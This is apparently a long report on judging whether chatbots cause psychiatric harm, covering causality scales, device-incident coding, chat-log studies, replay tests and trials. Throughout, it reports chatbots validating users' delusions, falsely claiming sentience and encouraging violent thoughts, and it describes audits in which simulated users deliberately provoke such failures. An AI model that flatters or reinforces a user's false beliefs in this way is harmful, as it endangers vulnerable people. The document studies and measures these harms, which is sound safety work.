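| 2. Timing | Carries over | Dates of the first use, the first heavy use and the first odd belief |
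| 3. Stopping | Needs redefining | The last message on the subject, to any chatbot |
| 4. Restarting | Needs redefining | The model, its stored memory and the subject of conversation |
| 5. Alternative causes | Carries over | Which causes came before the chatbot use and which resulted from it |
| 6. Placebo | Empty | |
| 7. Blood level | Empty | An answer is possible only if the user took or stopped a substance |
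| 8. Dose | Needs redefining | A measure of what the replies contained, as well as their number |
| 9. Earlier reaction | Carries over | Any earlier episode during chatbot use |
| 10. Objective evidence | Carries over | An examination by a clinician |

Timing is easier to establish for chatbots than for most drugs, because the log dates every message. The assessor can also use the log to see whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea. The assessor should look for symptoms that came before the heavy use, since a "yes" to question 2 adds two points even if the illness had already begun.

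Dose is the hardest to redefine. Hours and message counts are easy to obtain but may have little to do with the harm. Wan was sending more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, on subjects that included relationships and health insurance, and only a small part of her three-year history can have concerned lamotrigine. For delusions, a better measure might be the number of replies that endorsed the false belief. Two people would have to rate those replies without knowing how the user fared, and their ratings would have to agree. Question 8 would still be hard to answer, because a user who becomes more deluded will prompt more such replies, so the illness itself will raise the "dose".

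The effect of stopping is harder to interpret for a chatbot than for a medicine. A drug leaves the body at a roughly known rate, so doctors can estimate when its effects should fade. But a belief can outlast the conversation that produced it, and a person who closes the app may reread the log or take the same idea to another chatbot. Failure to improve after stopping is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot did not cause the harm. Restarting is also hard to interpret because the product may have changed in the meantime, as it had for Ms A. Researchers can replay a log to study how the chatbot responds, but this does not re-expose the patient, and it would be unethical to re-expose someone to see whether a psychosis returned.

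A placebo would have to be a chatbot that felt real to the user but had no effect, and nobody knows how to make one for a single patient. Without questions 6 and 7, the highest possible score falls from 13 to 11, while the threshold for "definite" stays at 9. The old cut-offs would not be justified on a shortened scale, particularly with three of the remaining questions redefined. Until somebody has tested a new version on chatbot cases, assessors would do better to publish their answers to the eight usable questions without adding them up, and to rate separately any link between the chatbot's advice and the user's act.

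## Examining the chatbot: fault codes, chat logs and replay tests

An assessor can answer all ten Naranjo questions without examining the product. This is reasonable for a medicine, since tablets from a sound batch are much alike. Medical devices break, lose power and give false readings, so a device maker that receives a report of harm must also check whether the device malfunctioned. Chatbots are closer to devices in this respect, because the same model can give two users opposite answers to the same question.

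### The seven groups of codes

Regulators record device incidents with a shared set of codes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). In February IMDRF (2026) published a guide to choosing the codes, with twenty worked examples. The last example is about AI software that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays so that radiologists look at those images first. The software missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease. Treatment started late and the patient went into intensive care. The investigation found that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses, so the software had treated patterns common in chronic lung disease as normal. The problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions.

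| Group | What the coder records | Chest X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| A: device problem | What went wrong with the device, as observed | False negative result (A090803) |
| G: component | The part involved | Computer software (G02008) |
| B: type of investigation | How the maker investigated | Log review (B24); analysis of information from the hospital (B15) |
| C: findings | What the investigation found | AI training/validation problem (C1010) |
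| D: conclusion | The root cause | Cause traced to AI training/validation process (D19) |
| E: signs and symptoms | The patient's condition | Pneumonia (E0733) |
| F: health impact | The consequences for the patient | Misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and treatment, disease progression, exacerbation of an existing condition |

"Patient" here means the user or anyone else the incident affects, so the codes could also cover a relative whom a deluded user attacked.

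IMDRF expects at least one code from every group in every report. It provides codes for information that is not yet known, such as "insufficient device problem information" (A26), "results pending completion of investigation" (C21) and "conclusion not yet available" (D16). This lets a maker that knows only the device's name file a correctly coded report on the first day, and readers can tell unknown information from a forgotten field. The codes for an unfinished investigation are not allowed in the final report.

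Coders must not record a device's normal function as a problem. An infusion pump that sounds an alarm because its tank is empty is working normally. IMDRF applies the same rule in an example where a patient collapses and a bystander or medic attaches an automated defibrillator. The device correctly detects that the heart rhythm is not shockable, and the patient dies. The coder enters "no apparent adverse event" for the device problem, "device problem excluded" for the findings and "death not related to reported adverse event" for the health impact.

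The rule for the health codes is less suitable for chatbots. MedDRA coders enter every reported event, whatever its cause, but IMDRF tells coders not to select any health effect except death unless they can confirm that it is related to the device. Read strictly, this rule would make a coder leave out a chatbot user's psychosis until someone had determined its cause. But IMDRF also tells coders to remove a health impact that later proves unrelated, which implies that they may enter it before confirming a link. For chatbots, it is much safer to enter the effect first and remove it if it proves unrelated.

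### A chatbot case in all seven groups

Suppose a regulator oversees a therapy chatbot as a medical device. A user with no psychiatric history tells the chatbot that her neighbours are signalling to each other with their porch lights. Over two weeks, it agrees with her and helps her keep a chart of the signals. She stops sleeping, and her family takes her to hospital with psychosis. The software ran without errors throughout, and the maker has read the full log.

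A coder could defend any of three sets of codes:

| Group | The chatbot malfunctioned | It worked normally, with a known risk | Nothing was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result (A0908) | Patient device interaction problem (A01) | No apparent adverse event (A25) |
| G | Computer software (G02008) | Computer software (G02008) | Not applicable (G07001) |
| B | Log review (B24) | Log review (B24) | Log review (B24) |
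| C | AI training/validation problem (C1010) | No device problem found (C19) | Device problem excluded (C1902) |
| D | Cause traced to AI training/validation process (D19) | Known inherent risk of device (D12) | Cause not established (D15) |
| E | Nearest psychiatric term | Nearest psychiatric term | No clinical signs, symptoms or conditions (E2403) |
| F | Serious illness (F12) | Serious illness (F12) | No health consequences (F26) |

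The three coders would agree only on the type of investigation. The third coder has followed the defibrillator example and left the woman's psychosis out of the record. The middle column follows an example in which hardened scar tissue formed around breast implants. This is a recognised complication, so the coder enters it as a known inherent risk and still records the harm to the patient.

The first column is also weak, because IMDRF's "incorrect result" codes suit tests and measurements, and a chatbot's agreement with a delusion is not much like either. The coder could instead choose "appropriate term not available" (A27), and somebody could then request a new code. In the annual round completed in March 2026, IMDRF accepted 128 of 380 requested changes, 43 of them to the device problem codes, according to its *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update*.

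### Malfunction or design

The chest X-ray example is the best argument for calling the chatbot's agreement a malfunction. The X-ray software also did what its training had prepared it to do, and IMDRF still treats the result as a device problem. FDA's definition of the matching conclusion (reproduced in CISMeF's *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process*) covers any problem traced to the process or data used to train an AI system. If training rewards a chatbot for agreeing with people, agreement with a delusion fits that definition. Such agreement is also avoidable. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in conversations with simulated users who had psychiatric problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly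 harmful behaviour).

The opposite argument is that developers want chatbots to be agreeable. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, an article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), López González writes that chatbots are designed to be agreeable in order to boost engagement. US senator Amy Klobuchar made a similar accusation at a congressional hearing in October 2025, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). The motive is open to dispute, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A reply that validates a user's feelings may be right for someone who has lost a parent and harmful to someone who believes her neighbours are watching her. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that risk was highest when supportive replies reinforced the simulated user's particular problem.

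It can also be hard to identify which reply was faulty. *Technological folie à deux* describes a feedback loop in which the chatbot validates a belief, the user returns with a firmer version of it, and the chatbot generates its next reply from text that now includes that version. Each reply may look like a reasonable continuation of the one before.

Whether to choose a malfunction code or "known inherent risk" probably depends on what the maker says the product is for. The X-ray software is supposed to find pneumonia, so a missed pneumonia is a failure by its maker's own standard. A therapy chatbot is supposed to improve a patient's mental health, and encouraging a delusion defeats that purpose, so the malfunction codes are the better choice. A general-purpose assistant has no such stated purpose, and its developer could argue that it continued the conversation as intended. In that case "known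 inherent risk" is more accurate, if the developer has told users about the risk.

A finding that the chatbot worked as designed would not clear the developer, because IMDRF has a conclusion code (D01) for causes traced to a device's design. One of the code's examples is a catheter that came apart because its design was not durable enough for repeated use. A coder can therefore name a chatbot's agreeableness as the root cause even if it is deliberate.

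### What a chat log contains

A chat log preserves the exposure itself, word for word, unlike the records in most drug cases. Several people can therefore rate the same replies independently.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose relatives did. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to all 391,562 messages, reading each with the three before it. On a sample of 560 messages that the researchers also coded by hand, the model's agreement with them (kappa 0.57) was close to their agreement with one another (0.61).

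Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and more than 80% showed some sign of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user, who believed that the chatbot was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while exchanging messages with it.

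These figures describe only conversations that went badly, because the researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions and had none from users who came to no harm. If 80% of replies to contented users are sycophantic too, the figure does little to explain what makes people ill. Moore, Anthis and colleagues say that their codes are not meant to be unique to delusional conversations. They also found that declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but write that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

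### What a log leaves out

A chat log doesn't show what happened outside the conversation unless the user mentioned it. She may have slept only three hours, started a stimulant or spent the evening with a friend who shared her suspicions. She may have deleted the most revealing conversations, or held them with another company's chatbot. The visible text can also omit material that shaped the replies, such as the developer's hidden instructions and the notes that some chatbots keep about a user between conversations.

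The user's state of mind is harder to judge from a chat log than the chatbot's replies are. One participant in the study by Moore, Anthis and colleagues wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Someone drafting a novel might write similar pages. Journalists had checked the real events in several of the study's logs, which supported some of the team's interpretations. An assessor with only the text would have to guess how far the user believed what they wrote.

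According to López González, psychiatrists at UCSF and researchers at Stanford plan to fill some of these gaps by comparing the chat logs of patients with mental illness to their psychiatric histories and treatment records. The group includes doctors who reported the case of Ms A. One of them, Karthik Sarma, distinguishes three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom, a question that also arose about the Danish man with the uploaded diary. It may bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may hasten or worsen an illness in someone already prone to it. The team also hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis. Developers could use these markers to restrict access or alert a child's parents. UCSF announced the study before it began, so the announcement gives no results.

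The combined records should help most with the first possibility, because they can show whether a patient's sleep and behaviour changed before the long conversations started. Separating the other two will be much harder, because no record shows who would have stayed well. A study of patients also can't show how many healthy people have logs that look just as alarming. Even so, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, based on health records alone, calls for prospective studies that include chat logs.

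### Replaying a conversation

When a device fails, the maker can test the device itself or another from the same batch. The chatbot equivalent is replay. A researcher sends a model the original conversation up to a chosen message, collects a new reply, and has it rated by someone who doesn't know which model produced it. If the same model repeatedly gives the harmful answer, the original answer was not a chance result. If another model rarely gives it, a safer answer was possible.

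One replay proves little, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and may answer the same message differently each time. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability *p*, then

probability of seeing no harmful reply in *n* runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a chatbot gives a particular reply 5% of the time, twenty runs have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing it. A tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer who reran a fatal conversation ten times and found nothing wrong would therefore have shown very little.

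In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned the logs of 18 harmed users into a standard replay test. They cut the logs into 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, and had newer models answer each user message in turn. Every model was less delusional and less sycophantic than the chatbots in the original logs, and did less to facilitate harm. But none was free of these behaviours, and larger or newer models were not consistently better. OpenAI and Google provided some of the funding.

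Their most useful result for causality assessment is that GPT-4o, an old model that had produced most of the original conversations, behaved substantially better when rerun than it had in the logs. The researchers expected some improvement because they had chosen conversations that went wrong, and a partly random process will usually do better on a second run after a bad first one. They add that the original product may have had hidden instructions, memory of earlier conversations or a slightly different version of the model. A mild replay therefore does not show that a user has exaggerated, or that the original reply was unusual for the product she used.

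The amount of earlier conversation also affects a chatbot's replies. Moore, Mock and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often when it was given more of the history. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested the effect of history with one invented conversation, in which a user becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. Five models received the same troubling messages at the start, after 50 turns and after all 116, and human raters judged the replies. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, according to 404 Media. A tester who pastes only the last message of a long conversation into a fresh window may get a reassuring answer that the user would not have received.

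### Tests with matched controls

Replays of real logs lack a comparison with ordinary messages. Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) included one in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type, covering delusions, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. For each, they wrote a control of similar length, structure and content without the psychotic element. On two days in August 2025, they sent all 158 prompts once to each of three versions of ChatGPT. Two clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced them.

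The table gives the odds of a worse rating for psychotic prompts, relative to the controls, within each version.

| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 43.37 | 18.44–112.80 |
| GPT-4o (earlier paid default) | 14.15 | 6.12–37.23 |
| GPT-5 Auto (paid default at the time) | 9.08 | 4.24–21.02 |

The study's main analysis modelled the three versions together and gave odds ratios of 25.84 for the free version and 8.53 for GPT-5 Auto, which is why press reports differ. Many reports also misread the odds ratios as ratios of rates. For example, Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) states that GPT-5 Auto gave less appropriate replies at nine times the rate for controls. If 5% of control prompts received a poor rating, an odds ratio of 9 would mean that about 32% of psychotic prompts did, which is six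 times the rate. An odds ratio of 43 would mean about 70%, or 14 times the rate.

Even after this correction the effect is very large, and the matched controls make the prompts' length or style an unlikely explanation. The blinding was incomplete because the clinicians could tell which prompts were psychotic. They may have judged replies to those prompts more strictly, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The ranking of the versions is less certain. In *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026), the study's senior researcher, Amandeep Jutla, says that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not differ statistically. Jutla also thinks that single prompts may understate the problem, since many reported cases involved very long conversations.

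The audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues used whole conversations. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played 30 kinds of user, each with one of five problems (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six things they wanted from the chatbot, such as approval for a risky plan. Each kind of user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Another AI model scored the replies.

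Concerning behaviour was highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It rose as the conversations went on. The same chatbots scored significantly lower with simulated users in good mental health. Grok 4 had the highest average score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest. Because Claude models had also played the users and scored the replies, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9 but was still the lowest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

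The scores don't estimate how often real users get such replies, because the simulated user was instructed to provoke a safety failure and could end the conversation once it had one. The standard for judging the replies was also rather imprecise. When 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges, the correlation between two clinicians' ratings was only 0.41, slightly below the 0.49 between a clinician's ratings and the AI judge's.

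The most informative part of the audit is an experiment on 482 of the conversations. The researchers found the first chatbot reply that scored 7 or more and replaced the user's message before it with a calmer one. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. In a second experiment, they kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a better one. Its next reply was then safer too, and a difference was still detectable over the following turns. Because each pair of conversations was identical up to the change, the experiments provide evidence that the change affected the chatbot's later replies, which a log alone cannot provide.

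### What the user would have done

None of these tests includes a real user who might change her mind in response to the model's replies. In *DelusionEval*, each new test returns to the original log, so after a model urges the user to see a doctor, the next message it receives is one she wrote in answer to a different reply. In the audit, another AI model writes the user's messages, and Weilnhammer and colleagues caution that their simulated users are not calibrated copies of real patients.

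*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* represents the user's reactions with a mathematical model of a person who weighs evidence perfectly. It varies how sycophantic the chatbot is and shows that sycophancy could be enough to lead even such a person into a false belief. This supports only general causation, and only if real people respond to agreement roughly as the model does.

Suppose the maker of the therapy chatbot replays the conversation about the porch lights 100 times on a newer version, which suggests seeing a doctor in 95 of the runs. This shows that a safer reply was achievable and supports the malfunction codes. But the woman might have ignored the advice, or taken her chart to another chatbot that same evening. Now suppose the old version endorses her belief in only three runs out of 100. The maker could fairly call the reply rare, but the log records that she received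 it, and a rare fault can injure someone as badly as a common one. In both cases, an assessor still has to judge from her history and behaviour whether a different reply would have kept her well.

Replay also becomes less reliable with time. Chatbot developers replace their models every few months, and OpenAI had issued at least two newer versions of ChatGPT by the time Shen and colleagues published their results. Outsiders can't rerun a model once the company withdraws it, and before then they usually reach it through a programming interface, without the instructions, filters and memory of the consumer product. Many device makers partly solve this problem by keeping samples from each batch, and IMDRF has a code for testing one of them (B02). A chatbot developer could likewise keep the exact model version, its hidden instructions and, for any conversation that led to a report of serious harm,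 whatever the system had stored about the user.

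## Comparing groups: trials, health records and background rates

Nobody can know what would have happened to the woman with the porch lights if she had never used the chatbot, because she lived through those two weeks only once. Researchers can answer that question for a group. Suppose they randomly assign 1,000 people to use a chatbot and 1,000 to go without, and 30 users and 20 non-users fall ill. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in family history, medication, sleep and all other factors, including unknown ones. Unless the difference is due to chance, the chatbot accounts for the ten extra cases.

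The trial can't show which ten of the 30 users the chatbot made ill, but it gives an assessor the prior odds that the Bayesian method needs, 10 to 20, or 1 to 2. The ten is a net figure, since a chatbot that made 15 people ill and kept five others well would produce the same result.

An adverse event rate that looks alarming on its own may be no higher than the rate in a comparison group. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Limbic Care, a therapy app built on generative AI, in 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. For six weeks, some participants used the app and the others used a digital workbook with the same exercises. A weekly survey asked everyone about any new "adverse physical or mental health events". In the app group, 37% reported at least one such event,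 compared with 38% in the workbook group.

The result is reassuring, but with groups of this size the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points either way, so the app could still have harmed several users in every hundred. A count of all events can also hide a rise in one kind, because unrelated events such as colds and family quarrels will outnumber any that the app causes. Limbic, the app's maker, ran the trial, and the participants knew which product they had.

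### How digital health trials define harm

Most trials of digital mental health tools have not assessed harm so systematically. Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, searched the ISRCTN registry, an international register of clinical trials. Of 2,546 trials of mental and behavioural disorders, 23 tested a digital treatment on people with a diagnosis and had published both a protocol and their main results. Few of the treatments were chatbots in the present sense, but researchers in the same tradition now test them.

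| What the trial documents contained | Trials (of 23) |
|---|---|
| Any mention of adverse events | 16 |
| A definition of an adverse event | 9 |
| At least one adverse event in the main results | 6 |
| Any reference to seriousness | 6 |
| Any account of relatedness | 4 in the abstract, 5 in the text |
| Any reference to expectedness | 2 |

The trials' definitions of adverse events had little in common. Three trials used a symptom checklist, five listed fatal or life-threatening events, and one counted a worsening of the same score that the treatment was meant to improve. Seven trials reported that no adverse events had occurred, and two described them as "not applicable". When a trial follows people with a mental illness for weeks and finds no unwanted health events, the most likely explanation is that nobody asked participants about them. Some trials that reported no adverse events listed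 reasons for dropping out that would have qualified as adverse events, including serious ones.

Contact with staff can also affect how many adverse events are recorded. *Effects of Remotely Delivered and Web-Based Interventions on Depression Severity*, a trial from the COVID-19 pandemic, recorded adverse event reports for 27% of people in a mindfulness course, 24% in an online therapy course and none in a third group. The third group had fewer conversations with the study team, and so fewer chances to mention a problem. The researchers related only two of the 20 reports to the trial, one of which was about a participant's anxiety over back pain during meditation.

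Studies of generative chatbots have not monitored adverse events any better than earlier chatbot studies did. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies from 2023 to 2025. None defined an adverse event, and only two had a formal system for monitoring them. Another review, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found no report of a serious event directly attributable to a chatbot, but the studies often did not report adverse events at all.

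A more careful protocol comes from a hospital in Chengdu, China. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention*, plan to give 60 of 120 surgical patients an AI system that answers questions about their recovery. They define "excessive reliance" on it by what the patient does, such as putting off a consultation despite warning symptoms or changing medication without asking a professional. Two coders could probably apply that definition consistently, which would be harder with "emotional dependence".

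The plan for judging relatedness is weaker. The investigators will sort events into "definitely related", "possibly related", "possibly unrelated" and "unrelated", but the two middle categories are hard to tell apart because an event that is possibly related is also possibly unrelated. They will also search the AI system's logs for signs of trouble. Only patients who have the system will have logs, so this extra searching will tend to find more harm in their group.

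In a randomised trial, comparing the groups can greatly reduce the need to judge whether each event was related to the chatbot. Readers can see whether the chatbot group had more events if investigators publish every event in each group. Investigators who publish only the events they consider related have already filtered the data by their own opinion about cause, and they are most likely to leave out harms that nobody expected.

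### "Definitely" and "possibly" related in the Kaia app

Once a product is on sale, there is usually no comparison group, so its maker has to judge cases one at a time. *Using Postmarket Surveillance to Assess Safety-Related Events in a Digital Rehabilitation App* (Jain, Norman and colleagues, 2021) describes how this was done for Kaia, an app that offers exercises, mindfulness and education for low back pain. Customer support staff screened users' messages for possible side effects and passed them to a doctor and a quality manager. This produced 199 medical messages over two years. Two researchers then classified each message without seeing each other's answers, and a third settled disagreements.

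They called an event "definitely related" if its timing was reasonable, it was a known or expected response to this kind of treatment, and the user's clinical state could not reasonably explain it. They called an event "possibly related" if the timing and pattern fitted but other factors could readily have produced it. This category also included events with vague timing or with a pre-existing condition as a plausible cause.

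There was no category for unrelated or unassessable events. One user reported having had surgery and did not answer requests for details. The researchers did not know what kind of surgery it was or why the user needed it, but they rated it "possibly related". Under the WHO-UMC system it would have been "unassessable", which more accurately describes what they knew.

The condition about known responses makes sense for exercise, because physiotherapists already know that it can cause sore muscles. For chatbots, it would prevent the first cases of any new harm from being classed as "definitely related", however good the evidence. The Naranjo scale's question about previous reports has the same fault to a lesser degree, because an early case scores only one point lower.

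Of 138,337 Kaia users, 125 reported an adverse event, or 0.09% (the paper's discussion misprints this as 0.9%). The rate among Limbic's users was about 400 times as high. The two apps treat different conditions, and the average Kaia user was active on only seven days, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Limbic asked users about events every week, while Kaia relied on users to report them unprompted. Only 83 of the events were increased pain, which is implausibly few for so many people with back pain.

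Jain and colleagues acknowledge that reporting bias is likely. The app recorded 1,004,430 active days of use, or about 7,000 for each reported event, so their measure of exposure is more reliable than their count of events. Chatbot developers have equally good records of exposure. But an exact number of days doesn't correct for an incomplete count of harms, and estimates of harm per use based on incident data have the same problem.

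### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) studied 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 had access to Therabot and 104 did not, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user's suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

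The first count covers health events in users, and the second covers faults in the product. Neither can be compared with the control group, because people without a chatbot wrote no messages for staff to read. The chatbot users may have had suicidal thoughts before the trial, and people on the waiting list may have had just as many crises that nobody saw.

Papers that cite the trial can also leave out the interventions. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of a chatbot for students, states that Heinz and colleagues noted no adverse events. That may be correct under whatever definition the trial used, but the pilot study does not mention that staff stepped in 15 times.

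Safety alerts are a poor measure of how many adverse events occurred. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot evaluation, 8% of participants triggered an automatic alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found none that required them to contact the user. The alerts may have been false alarms or early warnings, and without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether using the chatbot made alerts more or less likely.

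Woebot Health used a closer comparison to test its own product. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) gave 81 adults a version of the Woebot app with generative AI and 79 others a version with scripted replies. The two-week trial recorded no serious adverse events and no adverse events related to the device. Staff also read all 2,207 generated replies and found no breach of the app's rules, although one reply to a hungover user said that drinking can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

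The blinding in this trial seems to have worked. 66% of the generative group and 34% of the scripted group correctly identified their version, which suggests that about two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative one. It may be impossible to build an inert chatbot, but researchers can hide from users which of two chatbots they are using. Such a trial can show whether generative AI adds a risk, but not whether the two versions have a risk in common.

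### Randomised studies of general chatbot use

Most of the suspected harms involve general-purpose or companion chatbots, which people use without a therapist or a treatment plan. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The table gives regression coefficients for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5). A positive coefficient means more loneliness or more dependence.

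| Comparison | Loneliness | Dependence | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | Yes |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | No |

The effects of voice and topic are small. They are also less certain than the last column suggests, because the analysis adjusts for time spent with ChatGPT, and the voice groups spent more (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). Adjusting for something the treatment changed can bring back bias that random assignment removes. The apparent advantages of voice also faded among people who used it for longer.

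The link between time and dependence attracted the most attention. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, even after allowing for their earlier scores. A rise in harm with dose is one of Bradford Hill's viewpoints for judging causation, so this is some evidence that longer use caused harm. But random assignment does not support this part of the study, because each person chose how long to talk. A bad month might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to use ChatGPT.

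On average, the participants became slightly less lonely and spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every group used a chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) included a group without one. It randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. This is the right design for the question, but with about 60 people in each group, the trial could detect only fairly large effects.

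### Why trials miss rare events and heavy users

A trial in which nobody becomes psychotic does not show that the risk is zero. If a harm strikes each user with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no case among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula that applies to replaying a conversation. Setting this to 5% gives a rule of thumb:

highest risk still compatible with no cases ≈ 3 / *n*.

The table applies the rule to the chatbot users in four of the trials, supposing that none of them had developed the harm.

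| Trial | Chatbot users | Risk it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Campellone and colleagues (generative version) | 81 | 3.7% |
| Heinz and colleagues | 106 | 2.8% |
| McFadyen and colleagues | 322 | 0.9% |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 0.3% |

A 0.3% risk would affect 2.4 million of 800 million users. Pooling trials offers limited help because the combined sample can still be small. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found ten studies that measured depression, with 1,301 participants in total, including the control groups.

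Comparing two groups takes far more people than looking for a single case. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode in a given month, and a chatbot doubles the risk. A one-month trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Only developers could easily run a trial this large, since they can give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users. They would still need to find out who fell ill, and they could learn this from chat logs only if users mentioned it.

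Trials also tend to exclude the people who seem most at risk. McFadyen and colleagues turned away anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm. Campellone and colleagues excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. These exclusions are easy to defend, but they mean the results are weak evidence about people in a crisis. When staff step in during a trial, as they did with Therabot, they may prevent harm that an unsupervised user would have suffered.

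People who volunteer for trials also use chatbots much less than the people in the published cases. Participants in the study by Fang and colleagues averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages during the trial, whereas Bowen Wan was sending more than 1,500 a week to ChatGPT. If harm begins only after hours of conversation a day, these trials would have missed it, and ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign people to that much use.

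### Searching psychiatric records

Health records cover patients whom trials leave out. The largest search so far, published in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, was by Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who used records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. Petrova (2026) describes the method in *AI and mental health*. The records contained more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings of "ChatGPT", which they generated with ChatGPT.

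The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen independently read them for signs that chatbot use had contributed to symptoms, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them. Six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about methods of self-harm, and five had used chatbots to count calories in ways that reinforced an eating disorder. A few others had mania or compulsive use in obsessive-compulsive disorder. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

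The 38 cases are brief, second-hand reports, which limits what they can show about cause. The researchers judged clinicians' notes, which were often based on what patients had said, and nobody compared these patients with similar ones who did not use chatbots. That comparison matters because delusions often worsen without a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research*, a statement on the study, says that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. Østergaard also comments there that chatbots appear to "contribute significantly" to entrenching delusions, which goes further than this study design can support.

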